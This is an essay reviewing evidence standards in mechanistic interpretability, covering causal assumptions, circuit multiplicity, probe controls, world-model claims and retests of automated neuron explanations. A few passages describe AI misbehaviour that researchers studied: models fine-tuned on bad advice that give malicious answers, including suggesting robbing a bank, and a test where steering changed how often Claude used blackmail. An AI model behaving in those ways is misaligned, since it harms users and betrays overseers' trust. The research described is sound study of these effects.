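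Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten interpretability papers listed their assumptions. None had a section on them, although six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three had a partial check. In five, the researchers cited their method's score as support for a causal claim without explaining why a good score would make the claim true. Lin and Liu call this substitution, and found a milder form in three more.

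Two of the ten papers came from Anthropic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract features from a small model, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet. Lin and Liu gave both papers the same codes: an implied causal claim, no explicit statement of assumptions, no test of them, and substitution. A conference paper by Conmy and colleagues on automated circuit discovery also received these codes, so the pattern isn't unique to companies.

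Lin and Liu most want the two Anthropic papers to state the assumption that an SAE recovers the model's own units, rather than just one of many workable ways to divide up its activations. One reason to doubt it is that Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Bricken and colleagues say in their subtitle that they extracted many interpretable features, which can be true even if another SAE would have extracted different ones. But the claim that those features are the pieces the model computes with depends on the assumption.

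The audit has weaknesses. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, a single person coded them, and at least one description is wrong. They write that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, but the paper's subtitle says the model was a one-layer transformer. The mistake doesn't affect the codes, but it suggests that readers should check the other descriptions before relying on them.

In a larger check, two people coded 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper has such a section. They counted substitution in 19 to 26 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. The evidence shows only that readers of ten well-known papers had to work out the assumptions. Whether journals and conferences should require authors to list them is a question about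 publishing practices.

### What it takes to give a component a role

Researchers often go beyond saying that a component matters and say what it does. For example, they have given attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, names such as "name mover". They usually support a name with several kinds of evidence: removing the head harms the behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its original activations repairs the harm.

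Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether heads that pass those three tests also pass a fourth, transfer. If a head carries the instruction "add", moving its activations into a prompt that asks for subtraction should push the model towards adding. Quirke tried this on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke works at the AI company Martian and helped write the call for auditing by Lan and colleagues.

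One case involved sums with clock times in a Qwen model. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, leaving it with less than a sixth of its former probability. The largest effect on any other type of question was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activations while the model read the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Many researchers would have called the leading head a time-arithmetic head on this evidence.

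Quirke then copied the head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. But the corresponding rise was larger, 1.338, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation and there was no new operation to carry over. The head had moved something about the prompt, but apparently nothing specific to addition. Quirke reports eight heads or groups of heads whose activations repaired the damage in this way, and none passed the transfer test.

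These failures do not prove that the heads carry no instructions. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and a transfer may have failed because his method was too weak. When he checked whether the method could work, it sometimes did. An activation pattern known to represent a task raised a Qwen model's success rate from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but it had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. In a tiny model trained for the purpose, the method could override the instruction in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive.

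"Removing this head impairs time arithmetic" is an accurate and useful description of the result. "This head performs time addition" goes further, because it implies that the head's activations will work in another prompt, which nobody has shown in these cases.

### Is it only shorthand?

Specialists reply that their colleagues understand "encodes" to mean "is decodable from", and "the circuit" to mean the circuit that the paper has just described. On this view, an auditor who takes the words literally is criticizing a convention.

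Joshi and colleagues grant much of the point, accepting that "encodes" is often informal and that "the circuit" may be just a name. In their own paper, the codebook places "encodes" at the third level, but a checklist for authors a few pages later lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Researchers writing about this very problem used one word at two levels, which is good evidence that the shorthand exists and also shows how easily it causes confusion.

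Shorthand also explains few of the gaps in the audit. Joshi and colleagues found that 12 of the 99 gaps came solely from conventional verbs and the word "the". By the annotators' coding, the other 87 had some further basis.

A shorthand is harmless if it seldom misleads people who take it literally. Taken literally, "the circuit" means there is only one, and several studies have looked for others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small networks, several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical proof that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with network size that some are bound to produce almost the same output.

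*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the defence. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one simple task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C again, and has to produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits' connections differed each time, even when the extraction was repeated with tokens of similar frequency. Yet the connections from one circuit also helped with the tokens used to find another, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core gave at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The method could also detect real differences, as it did in small models that had learned two separate rules. It would therefore have been fair to write "the mechanism" in this case, but not "the circuit", because the connections varied.

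*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that circuits change with defensible analysis choices and that the resulting circuits aren't interchangeable. Yavuz got mixed results when he followed up on a Goodfire demonstration, in which removing 18 neurons from a larger Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". He built similar riddles for three smaller models, chose 12 neurons for each, and tested all 4,096 possible subsets. In one model, four of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* riddle. Among the riddles where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute the demonstration. But his results mean that readers shouldn't assume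 only that set of 18 would change the answer until someone tests other sets.

The defence is therefore reasonable among specialists who know this literature and can look up what an author meant. It is much weaker for a companion post, whose readers have no reason to know that an author may write "the" and mean "a".

### Two sentences rewritten

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) is a companion post about emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject, such as car maintenance, may start giving malicious answers about others. One such model, asked for ways to make money quickly, suggested robbing a bank. The post's subtitle gives an explanation: "A misaligned persona feature controls emergent misalignment."

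The paper uses the same verb as the post, so comparing the two would not expose a problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They picked out 1,000 features that became more active after training on bad data, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. One of the ten responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced such answers. They measured these effects on 44 prompts and limited the steering so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

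This is strong evidence of intervention, and it supports "changes". The word "controls" suggests that the feature is the one lever that matters, and the results don't go that far. As OpenAI acknowledges further down the post, steering almost cured the model trained on insecure code but not the one trained on bad legal information. Six months later, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described a different feature, linked to the model's normal helpful manner. Strengthening that feature brought misaligned answers below 1 per cent in every misaligned model tested, a stronger corrective effect than any other feature had. A subtitle that fits the evidence need not be much longer:

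> Changing one persona feature in GPT-4o makes misaligned answers more or less common.

The second sentence comes from the post's opening summary: "The model learned this pattern from training on data that describes bad behavior." The evidence here is only association. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the model as it was before fine-tuning, so it's fair to say that the pattern already existed then. They also found that quotations from war criminals and fictional villains activate it strongly. But they did not test whether those texts produced the pattern, which would mean training a model without them and seeing whether the pattern still formed. The sentence could read:

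> This pattern is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the model may have learned it from text of that kind.

OpenAI's own conclusion to the post is nearly as careful. There, the model's personas are "presumably" a result of training on varied internet text.

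## When a probe result is called a world model

People use some probe results to support claims much larger than "the model encodes X". Suppose a researcher gives a language model the names of several thousand cities, fits a probe to the activations, and finds that it predicts latitude well. Someone summarizing the result may change "latitude is decodable" to "the model represents space", and a headline writer may change that to "the model has a map of the world". Another writer may then claim that the model understands the world, based on the same experiment.

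A careful paper can describe the same result in both cautious and stronger terms. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed open models for the locations of places and the dates of people and events. They write in the methods section that successful decoding doesn't imply that the model uses the information. But the title uses the verb "represent", in the abstract they credit the models with "basic ingredients of a world model", and they caption the first figure "Spatial and temporal world models of Llama-2-70b". They also state that these representations are not a dynamic causal world model, but a reader who shares only the figure and its caption will leave out that caveat.

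### Two meanings of the term

Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means, as *Beyond World Models* (2025) points out. In the weak sense, a model has a world model if researchers can decode some property of the world from its activations. In the strong sense, the model has a coherent structure that it uses to produce its answers and can apply to new situations. A taxi driver who has memorised a thousand routes may always know which district the taxi is in, which is enough for the weak sense. For the strong sense, the driver must also be able to find a way round a closed road.

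Association, the lowest of the three causal levels, is evidence for the weak sense of "world model", while the strong sense needs interventions and other evidence. Some researchers choose a definition near the weak end and say so. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) defines a spatial world model as a linear representation of physical space and the arrangement of objects. The title is fair by that definition, but most people who read it won't know the definition.

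Companies also use the term for generative systems. *Beyond World Models* lists video generators, simulated games and 3D scene models, including one from World Labs, among the systems now called world models. An announcement of such a product describes what the system was built to generate and may include no claim about activations.

### What a linear probe measures

The probe for Texas sorted sentences into two classes. To predict a number such as latitude, researchers use the same weighted sum as the prediction itself:

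ŷ = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations for the last token of a place's name, and ŷ is the predicted latitude. The fitting procedure picks the weights w that make this total as small as possible over the training places, where y is the true latitude:

sum of (y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

The first part adds up the squared errors. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without a penalty the probe could fit accidents in the training data, since it has one weight for every activation, which means 4,096 weights for the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 for the largest. Researchers then score the probe on places it has not seen:

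R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

A score of 1 means the probe's predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average latitude every time. Predictions worse than that get a negative score.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe on the true coordinates of places, and they raise the resulting objection themselves. If the activations only marked which country a place is in, the probe could learn to assign each country its average latitude and longitude. The predictions would then look like a map even though the geography came from the probe.

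### Subtracting a control

A flexible probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They give each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train an identical probe to predict those labels. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They then subtract:

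selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

An example with invented numbers shows how much subtracting the control accuracy can change a probe result. Researchers collect 10,000 sentences that mention 500 towns, half of them north of the equator, and train probes to predict each town's hemisphere. The test sentences are new, but the towns in them also appear in the training sentences. For the control, the researchers flip a coin for each town and use the result as its label.

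| Probe (all figures invented) | Accuracy on hemisphere | Accuracy on coin flips | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 95% | 89% | 6 points |
| Linear | 93% | 64% | 29 points |

The 95 per cent accuracy that a press release would quote is weak evidence that the activations represent the hemisphere in any usable form, because the same kind of probe gets 89 per cent on labels that have no connection with geography. This doesn't mean that only 6 points of the accuracy reflect geographic information, since a probe that could memorise the labels may not have needed to. The linear probe is less accurate but provides much better evidence.

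Hewitt and Liang's own results follow this pattern. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. A small neural network scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 on the control, which used a random rule, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2, a selectivity of 26. On a grammar task, one neural network did slightly better on the control than on the real task. Using a control can also reverse a conclusion about which layer holds the information. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 points against 26.

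Control tasks have critics. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe learned random tags with 74 per cent accuracy and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that random labels can be independent of the activations. Control tasks are still used, however. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will work. Earlier activations work more often, so a probe could score well just by distinguishing early activations from late ones. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes still beat the shuffled-label versions.

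Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This is true in the sense that the probe did not merely memorise the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information or had to work anything out. Most of Gurnee and Tegmark's data illustrate the second point. They tested their probes on names that were not in the training set, so a probe could not have memorised the answers and a random-label control would score close to chance. Selectivity would therefore be high even if the activations contained only information about which words tend to occur near each name.

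### A board game inside a network

The best evidence for world models comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University trained a small GPT-type network to continue lists of moves. The training data didn't include the rules or any description of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games from human tournaments.

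The first version's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. A network trained without one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02 per cent on games that began with that move, so the first version had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues then probed for the state of each square: black, white or empty. They ran the same probes on a network with random weights as a control.

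| Probe | Lowest error, random weights | Lowest error, trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Small neural network | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe recovered little more from the trained network than from an untrained one. The neural-network probe did recover information that training had added, but a probe of that kind might have computed the board itself rather than read it from the network.

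Li and colleagues tested this by adjusting the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then checking whether the network's moves suited the altered board. They counted as an error each illegal move the network included and each legal move it left out. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59, so the network can't have been recalling a game it had seen.

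Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed the doubt about the complicated probe by using a linear one. The network plays both sides, and it tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black. A linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but only 75 per cent with "black", "white" and "empty". Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the network's moves as reliably as the earlier method, with 0.10 errors per position. A failed probe can therefore mean that researchers looked for the right information in the wrong form. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, was then working independently, and his coauthors were at the University of Michigan and Harvard.

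Two findings count against a grander reading of the probe result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of the network, so a readable board is not a sign of elaborate reasoning. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network had often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be decoded, so it must have found some of those moves another way.

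### A map of the world, or of its countries

Gurnee and Tegmark, both at MIT, studied real language models instead of a toy network. They ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2 and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. On unseen places, R² rose from 0.88 for the smallest model to 0.91 for the largest. For the year in which historical figures died, it rose from 0.79 to 0.84. For places within New York City, even the largest model reached only 0.36.

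To test the worry about countries, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model has learned the layout. They also found individual neurons that track dates. In an intervention on only three prompts, fixing one of these neurons at different values changed the decade that the model gave for a song, a film and a book.

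In 2026 the psychologist Elan Barenholtz, of Florida Atlantic University, added the control that was missing. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it appears near. Nothing processes the name at all. He also tried static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places or people with the same name. On the places and people that have such a vector, the results were:

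| Source of the numbers | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word embeddings | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Static Wikipedia vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B (small language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Word associations alone explain much of a probe's success. Barenholtz found that names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places are closer to American universities. Llama-2 is clearly better than the Wikipedia vectors at locating places, but its lead on dates is too small to distinguish from chance.

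The most damaging comparison is with a predictor given only each place's country, which scores an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2. An R² of 0.9 therefore can't show that a model has anything more detailed than a list of countries with rough positions. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlate with the true values at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every set of numbers he tried did worse than guessing the average.

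Barenholtz's results undermine the contrast in Gurnee and Tegmark's abstract between "superficial statistics" and representations that reflect the real world, because superficial statistics would also produce most of their evidence for such representations. The results don't affect their weaker claim, that location is decodable. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. The Wikipedia vectors also had an advantage, since someone had already worked out which place each name meant, and the place names came from Wikipedia titles.

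### The same control on a company's claim

The Othello and map studies came from universities and independent researchers, so a company that cites them for its own model is relying on results about other networks. Barenholtz also examined a company's claim about its own product. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they could tell from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations which emotion a character in a story was feeling. They interpret the activations "as encoding the broad concept of a particular emotion". The subject is emotion instead of geography, but the inference is the same, from a decoded property to a concept that the model holds.

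To try to rule out a simpler explanation, the Anthropic researchers had told Claude to write the stories without naming the emotion or using a synonym, so a probe could not just detect the word "desperate". Barenholtz objects that this removes the word but leaves the words that usually appear around it. In Anthropic's sample story about desperation, a man faces arrest, has lost his job, and has been left by his wife.

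One test used 709 stories from an independent replication, which followed the same instructions but had a different model write the stories. Averaged static word vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. The safeguard evidently doesn't exclude word associations. Anthropic had not released its own stories, so this tests the safeguard and not Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude with these directions and changed its behaviour, including how often it used blackmail in a test. The word-vector comparison doesn't undermine that result, which is much better support for saying that the directions affect the model's behaviour. They call these "functional emotions" and don't claim that Claude feels anything.

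### Streets that cannot exist

A model may hold accurate fragments that don't fit together. Vafa, Chen and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Cornell tested for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using Manhattan's streets. They generated turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides, then trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to predict the next turn. The models did well on the usual tests. Nearly all their turns were legal, a probe could identify the current intersection from the activations more than 90 per cent of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips.

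Producing legal next steps is poor evidence of a world model, as an example in the paper shows. In a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 squares high, players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its move will be legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. Their compression test used pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination. A model with a coherent map should accept the same onward directions after both. Their distinction test used routes that lead to different situations, where the model should identify the directions that are possible in one but not the other.

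| Training data | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid trips with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The last column shows the practical effect. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, as a closed road forces a detour. The shortest-route model completed 99 per cent of its trips without detours, but only 69 per cent when the researchers changed one turn in a hundred and 8 per cent when they changed one in ten.

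They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. To check whether a few errors could have caused this, they added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map. The map drawn from those directions was far closer to the real one.

The compression score is strict. The researchers sampled 30 onward routes and counted a failure if the model accepted even one turn after one approach but not after the other. A turn counted as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1 per cent, although they report trying other cut-offs. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a test without them, but agrees that probes can wrongly suggest that a world model is sound. The researchers' detour tests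 need no such cut-off and are the more persuasive part of their study.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to the two Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored close to perfect, with 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction. The one trained on tournament games scored 0.00 and 0.27, and when one move in ten was replaced, it completed only 5 per cent of its games legally. Yet anyone relying on Li and colleagues' neural-network probe would have credited the tournament network with a model of the board too, because the probe had read that network's board with an error of about 9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent from a network with random weights.

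### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), again from Harvard and MIT, tested whether a model can reuse what it has learned. The researchers trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Kepler could also predict orbits, from the shapes they trace, while Newton explained them with a force that applies to other problems too. The researchers wanted to know which of the two the transformer resembled.

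They call their method an "inductive bias probe", though it doesn't read activations. They train the model further on many small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, and see how it extends them to new cases. When the number of states is finite, as in a board game, and the answers are yes or no, they measure two probabilities:

respecting state = P(same answer, given the same state)

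distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer, given different states)

A model whose predictions rely on the right states should score well on both. For planets, the researchers used a version for continuous quantities, and the transformer scored poorly. They also trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the masses and to 1/r², where r is the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the best match was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The search found a different formula for each of four other samples. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses and positions, so the search itself worked.

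The 2025 results for Othello were also poor, and they revise the 2022 account. The researchers trained five types of network on 20 million games. The transformer trained on Othello scored about the same on the first measure as one that started the new tasks from scratch (about 0.70), but lower on the second (0.62, down from 0.84). For the other four types, training on Othello raised the first score and lowered the second. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, its incorrect boards often had the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had apparently kept enough information about the board to choose a legal move but lost much of the rest.

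Vafa and colleagues tested new networks, not the one that Li and colleagues had studied, and the new ones may have been weaker at the game. Vafa and colleagues say in one passage that about 90 per cent of their networks' top moves were legal and in another that nearly 100 per cent were, compared with 99.99 per cent for the earlier network.

A team at Stanford then found that the failure with planets depended on how the transformer received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noted that Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added in training, and varied how many past positions it could see. They then used linear probes to look for two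 kinds of quantity:

| Past positions visible | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given a long history of positions, the transformer seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. When it has only two positions, it must rely on local information, and something very close to Newton's force appears. So the earlier failure was not a limit of transformers in general. The ellipse-fitting version also predicted better over long stretches, so researchers choosing by prediction score would have picked the less Newtonian model.

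Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their study relies on linear probes, and they did not intervene on the force or repeat the test with new tasks. They have shown that the force can be decoded, a weaker finding than the one they set out to revise. They also describe an R² of 0.86 for the positions of the bins as "far from satisfactory" and treat 0.9 as partial, which is about what Gurnee and Tegmark's world map scored (0.88 to 0.91).

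### How far the interventions go

The case for the strong reading rests mainly on the Othello network trained on random games. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a "compelling affirmative example" of a model that updates an internal picture of a changing situation. Editing one square in the activations changed which moves the network predicted as legal, in line with the rules, even on impossible boards. Two teams showed this with different methods. The network later passed coherence tests designed after Li and colleagues had trained it. There is also some evidence from language models. Tehenan and colleagues decoded object positions from activations, checked that they were geometrically consistent, and intervened to see whether the model used them.

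One objection is that a large collection of local rules, each checking a few squares to decide whether one move is legal, would respond to a changed square in the same way, so the interventions prove only that the network uses information about the squares. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of the Othello network that found such a "bag of heuristics", and their own results on new tasks also suggest one. A defender can answer that a complete and consistent set of rules for a board is a model of the board, whatever form it takes. That seems right for playing Othello. But the two descriptions imply different results when the network is given a different task about the same board, and there the evidence so far favours the heuristics.

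The other reply concerns the training data. Random games and random walks cover the rules of Othello and the streets of Manhattan evenly, and models trained on them were much more coherent than models trained on purposeful behaviour, such as tournament play or shortest routes. People also write with a purpose, so a company's language model may be more like the model trained on tournament games. This is a guess, and language models also learn from vastly more data, but it is a good reason not to treat the best Othello result as evidence about a chatbot.

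There is good evidence that the Othello network trained on random games tracks the board and uses it to choose moves, but the broader claim that language models build models of the world needs evidence from language models, for each part of the world the claim covers.

### Five tests, in order

Readers who see "world model" in an announcement can check the paper for these tests. Each is harder to pass than a good probe score suggests, and claiming a world model in the strong sense requires passing all of them.

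1. Decodability: a simple probe recovers the property from activations on examples it has not seen.
2. Control: the probe clearly beats the same probe on random labels, on an untrained network and on static word vectors. For a map, it should also beat a predictor that knows only the country.
3. Intervention: changing the decoded property changes the model's output in the way the rules of that world require, preferably in situations that training could not have included.
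4. Generalisation: the structure still works when researchers leave out a whole continent, force a detour, or set a new task that depends on the same facts.
5. Coherence: different routes to the same situation lead the model to the same expectations, and its answers taken together describe a world that could exist.

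## Looking for replications and missing controls

Nobody outside Anthropic can run those five tests on Claude, because the company doesn't release the billions of numbers that make up the model. The same goes for OpenAI's and Google's leading models. Outsiders can still repeat an analysis on whatever data a company has released, try the method on an open model, or design a new test of the same claim.

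Repeating an analysis on released data catches calculation errors and lets a second team test whether a simpler method would have scored as well. If the results match, the reported numbers follow from the data, but any flaw in the data affects both analyses.

If the method produces the same effect in an open model, that is good evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to one company's model and tools, though it may be weaker or stronger in Claude. A single failed attempt seldom shows whether the open model is too small, the outsiders' tools are cruder, or the original claim is wrong.

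A claim gains the most support when it passes a new test, because the new test is unlikely to share the old one's weaknesses. If the claim fails, readers should check whether the new test measured what the company claimed.

Many retests also add a control that the original lacked, which can undermine the conclusion even when every original number is reproduced exactly. For example, if a network with random weights gets the same score as a trained one, the score is not evidence that training produced anything.

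### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

In May 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. This release is unusually easy to check, since OpenAI published the explanations, the scores and the code, and GPT-2 is itself open. The researchers, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scored an explanation by giving it to GPT-4 and asking how active the neuron would be on each token of some text:

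score = correlation(activations GPT-4 predicts from the explanation, real activations)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the explanation was no help. The text consisted of ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random.

The title *Language models can explain neurons in language models* is bolder than the results, and OpenAI admitted as much in its companion post of that name, writing that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly". The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). More than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. OpenAI took this to mean that, according to GPT-4, these explanations accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. It warned that even these explanations described only a correlation, might fail on unfamiliar text, and left out the neuron's effects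 on the rest of the network.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the best explanations to a new test on the same model. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 that scored 0.8 or more. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fitted the explanation and write sentences containing them. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and checked whether these fitted the explanation. This gave two measures:

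precision = share of fitting texts that activated the neuron

recall = share of activating texts that fitted the explanation

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. For example, GPT-4 had explained one neuron as responding to four-digit years, but the neuron responded to 1959 in one sentence and not to 2003 in another. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. Within the sample, OpenAI's score did not predict which explanations would do well.

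Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy with an imaginary neuron that responds only to "2000", which GPT-4 explains as "year 2000 and 2001". Ten excerpts will almost never include "2001", so the explanation can score perfectly even though half of what it predicts is wrong. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that this kind of scoring favours explanations that are too broad. OpenAI's team had also seen the problem, as the credits in the paper by Bills and colleagues name the member who "first noticed explanations were overly broad".

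Huang and colleagues then intervened on neurons in GPT-2. The model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they had on a sentence about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations linked them to a concept, then swapped the values of the top-ranked ones. On most tasks, this did no better than swapping random neurons. Number neurons were the one exception. Choosing neurons by how closely their activity tracked the concept worked far better.

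This is less damaging to OpenAI than it sounds, because the company had claimed only a correlation. Huang and colleagues also found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so part of the problem is using neurons as the unit of analysis. They thank two of the OpenAI researchers for discussing the evaluation with them.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalyzed OpenAI's released data. In a sample of 400 neurons, GPT-4's average score was 0.160, close to the overall average. Chen then tested a rule that ignores the explanations. The data files list each neuron's five most activating excerpts first, and the rule predicts full activity throughout those five and none elsewhere. It scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this shortcut. But its average of 0.16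 looks even weaker when a rule with no information about what the neuron responds to scores higher.

GPT-4's explanations are better than nothing, as OpenAI said. With a different scoring model, they averaged 0.197, compared with 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among neurons. But a high score doesn't mean that GPT-4 described the neuron correctly.

Anyone retesting this work also has to choose neurons carefully. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) compared OpenAI's instructions for GPT-4 with reworded versions. OpenAI's instructions did best on neurons that already had high scores, but those scores came from using OpenAI's instructions in the first place. The advantage disappeared on randomly chosen neurons.

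### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google had warned in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a neuron's top examples can mislead. They chose neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, and read the sentences that activated each one most. The sentences seemed to share a theme, but the theme could be illusory. One cause is that any common text dataset covers only a small part of possible English, so a neuron's top sentences from an encyclopedia may have something in common that its top sentences from elsewhere lack. They advised researchers to use several datasets.

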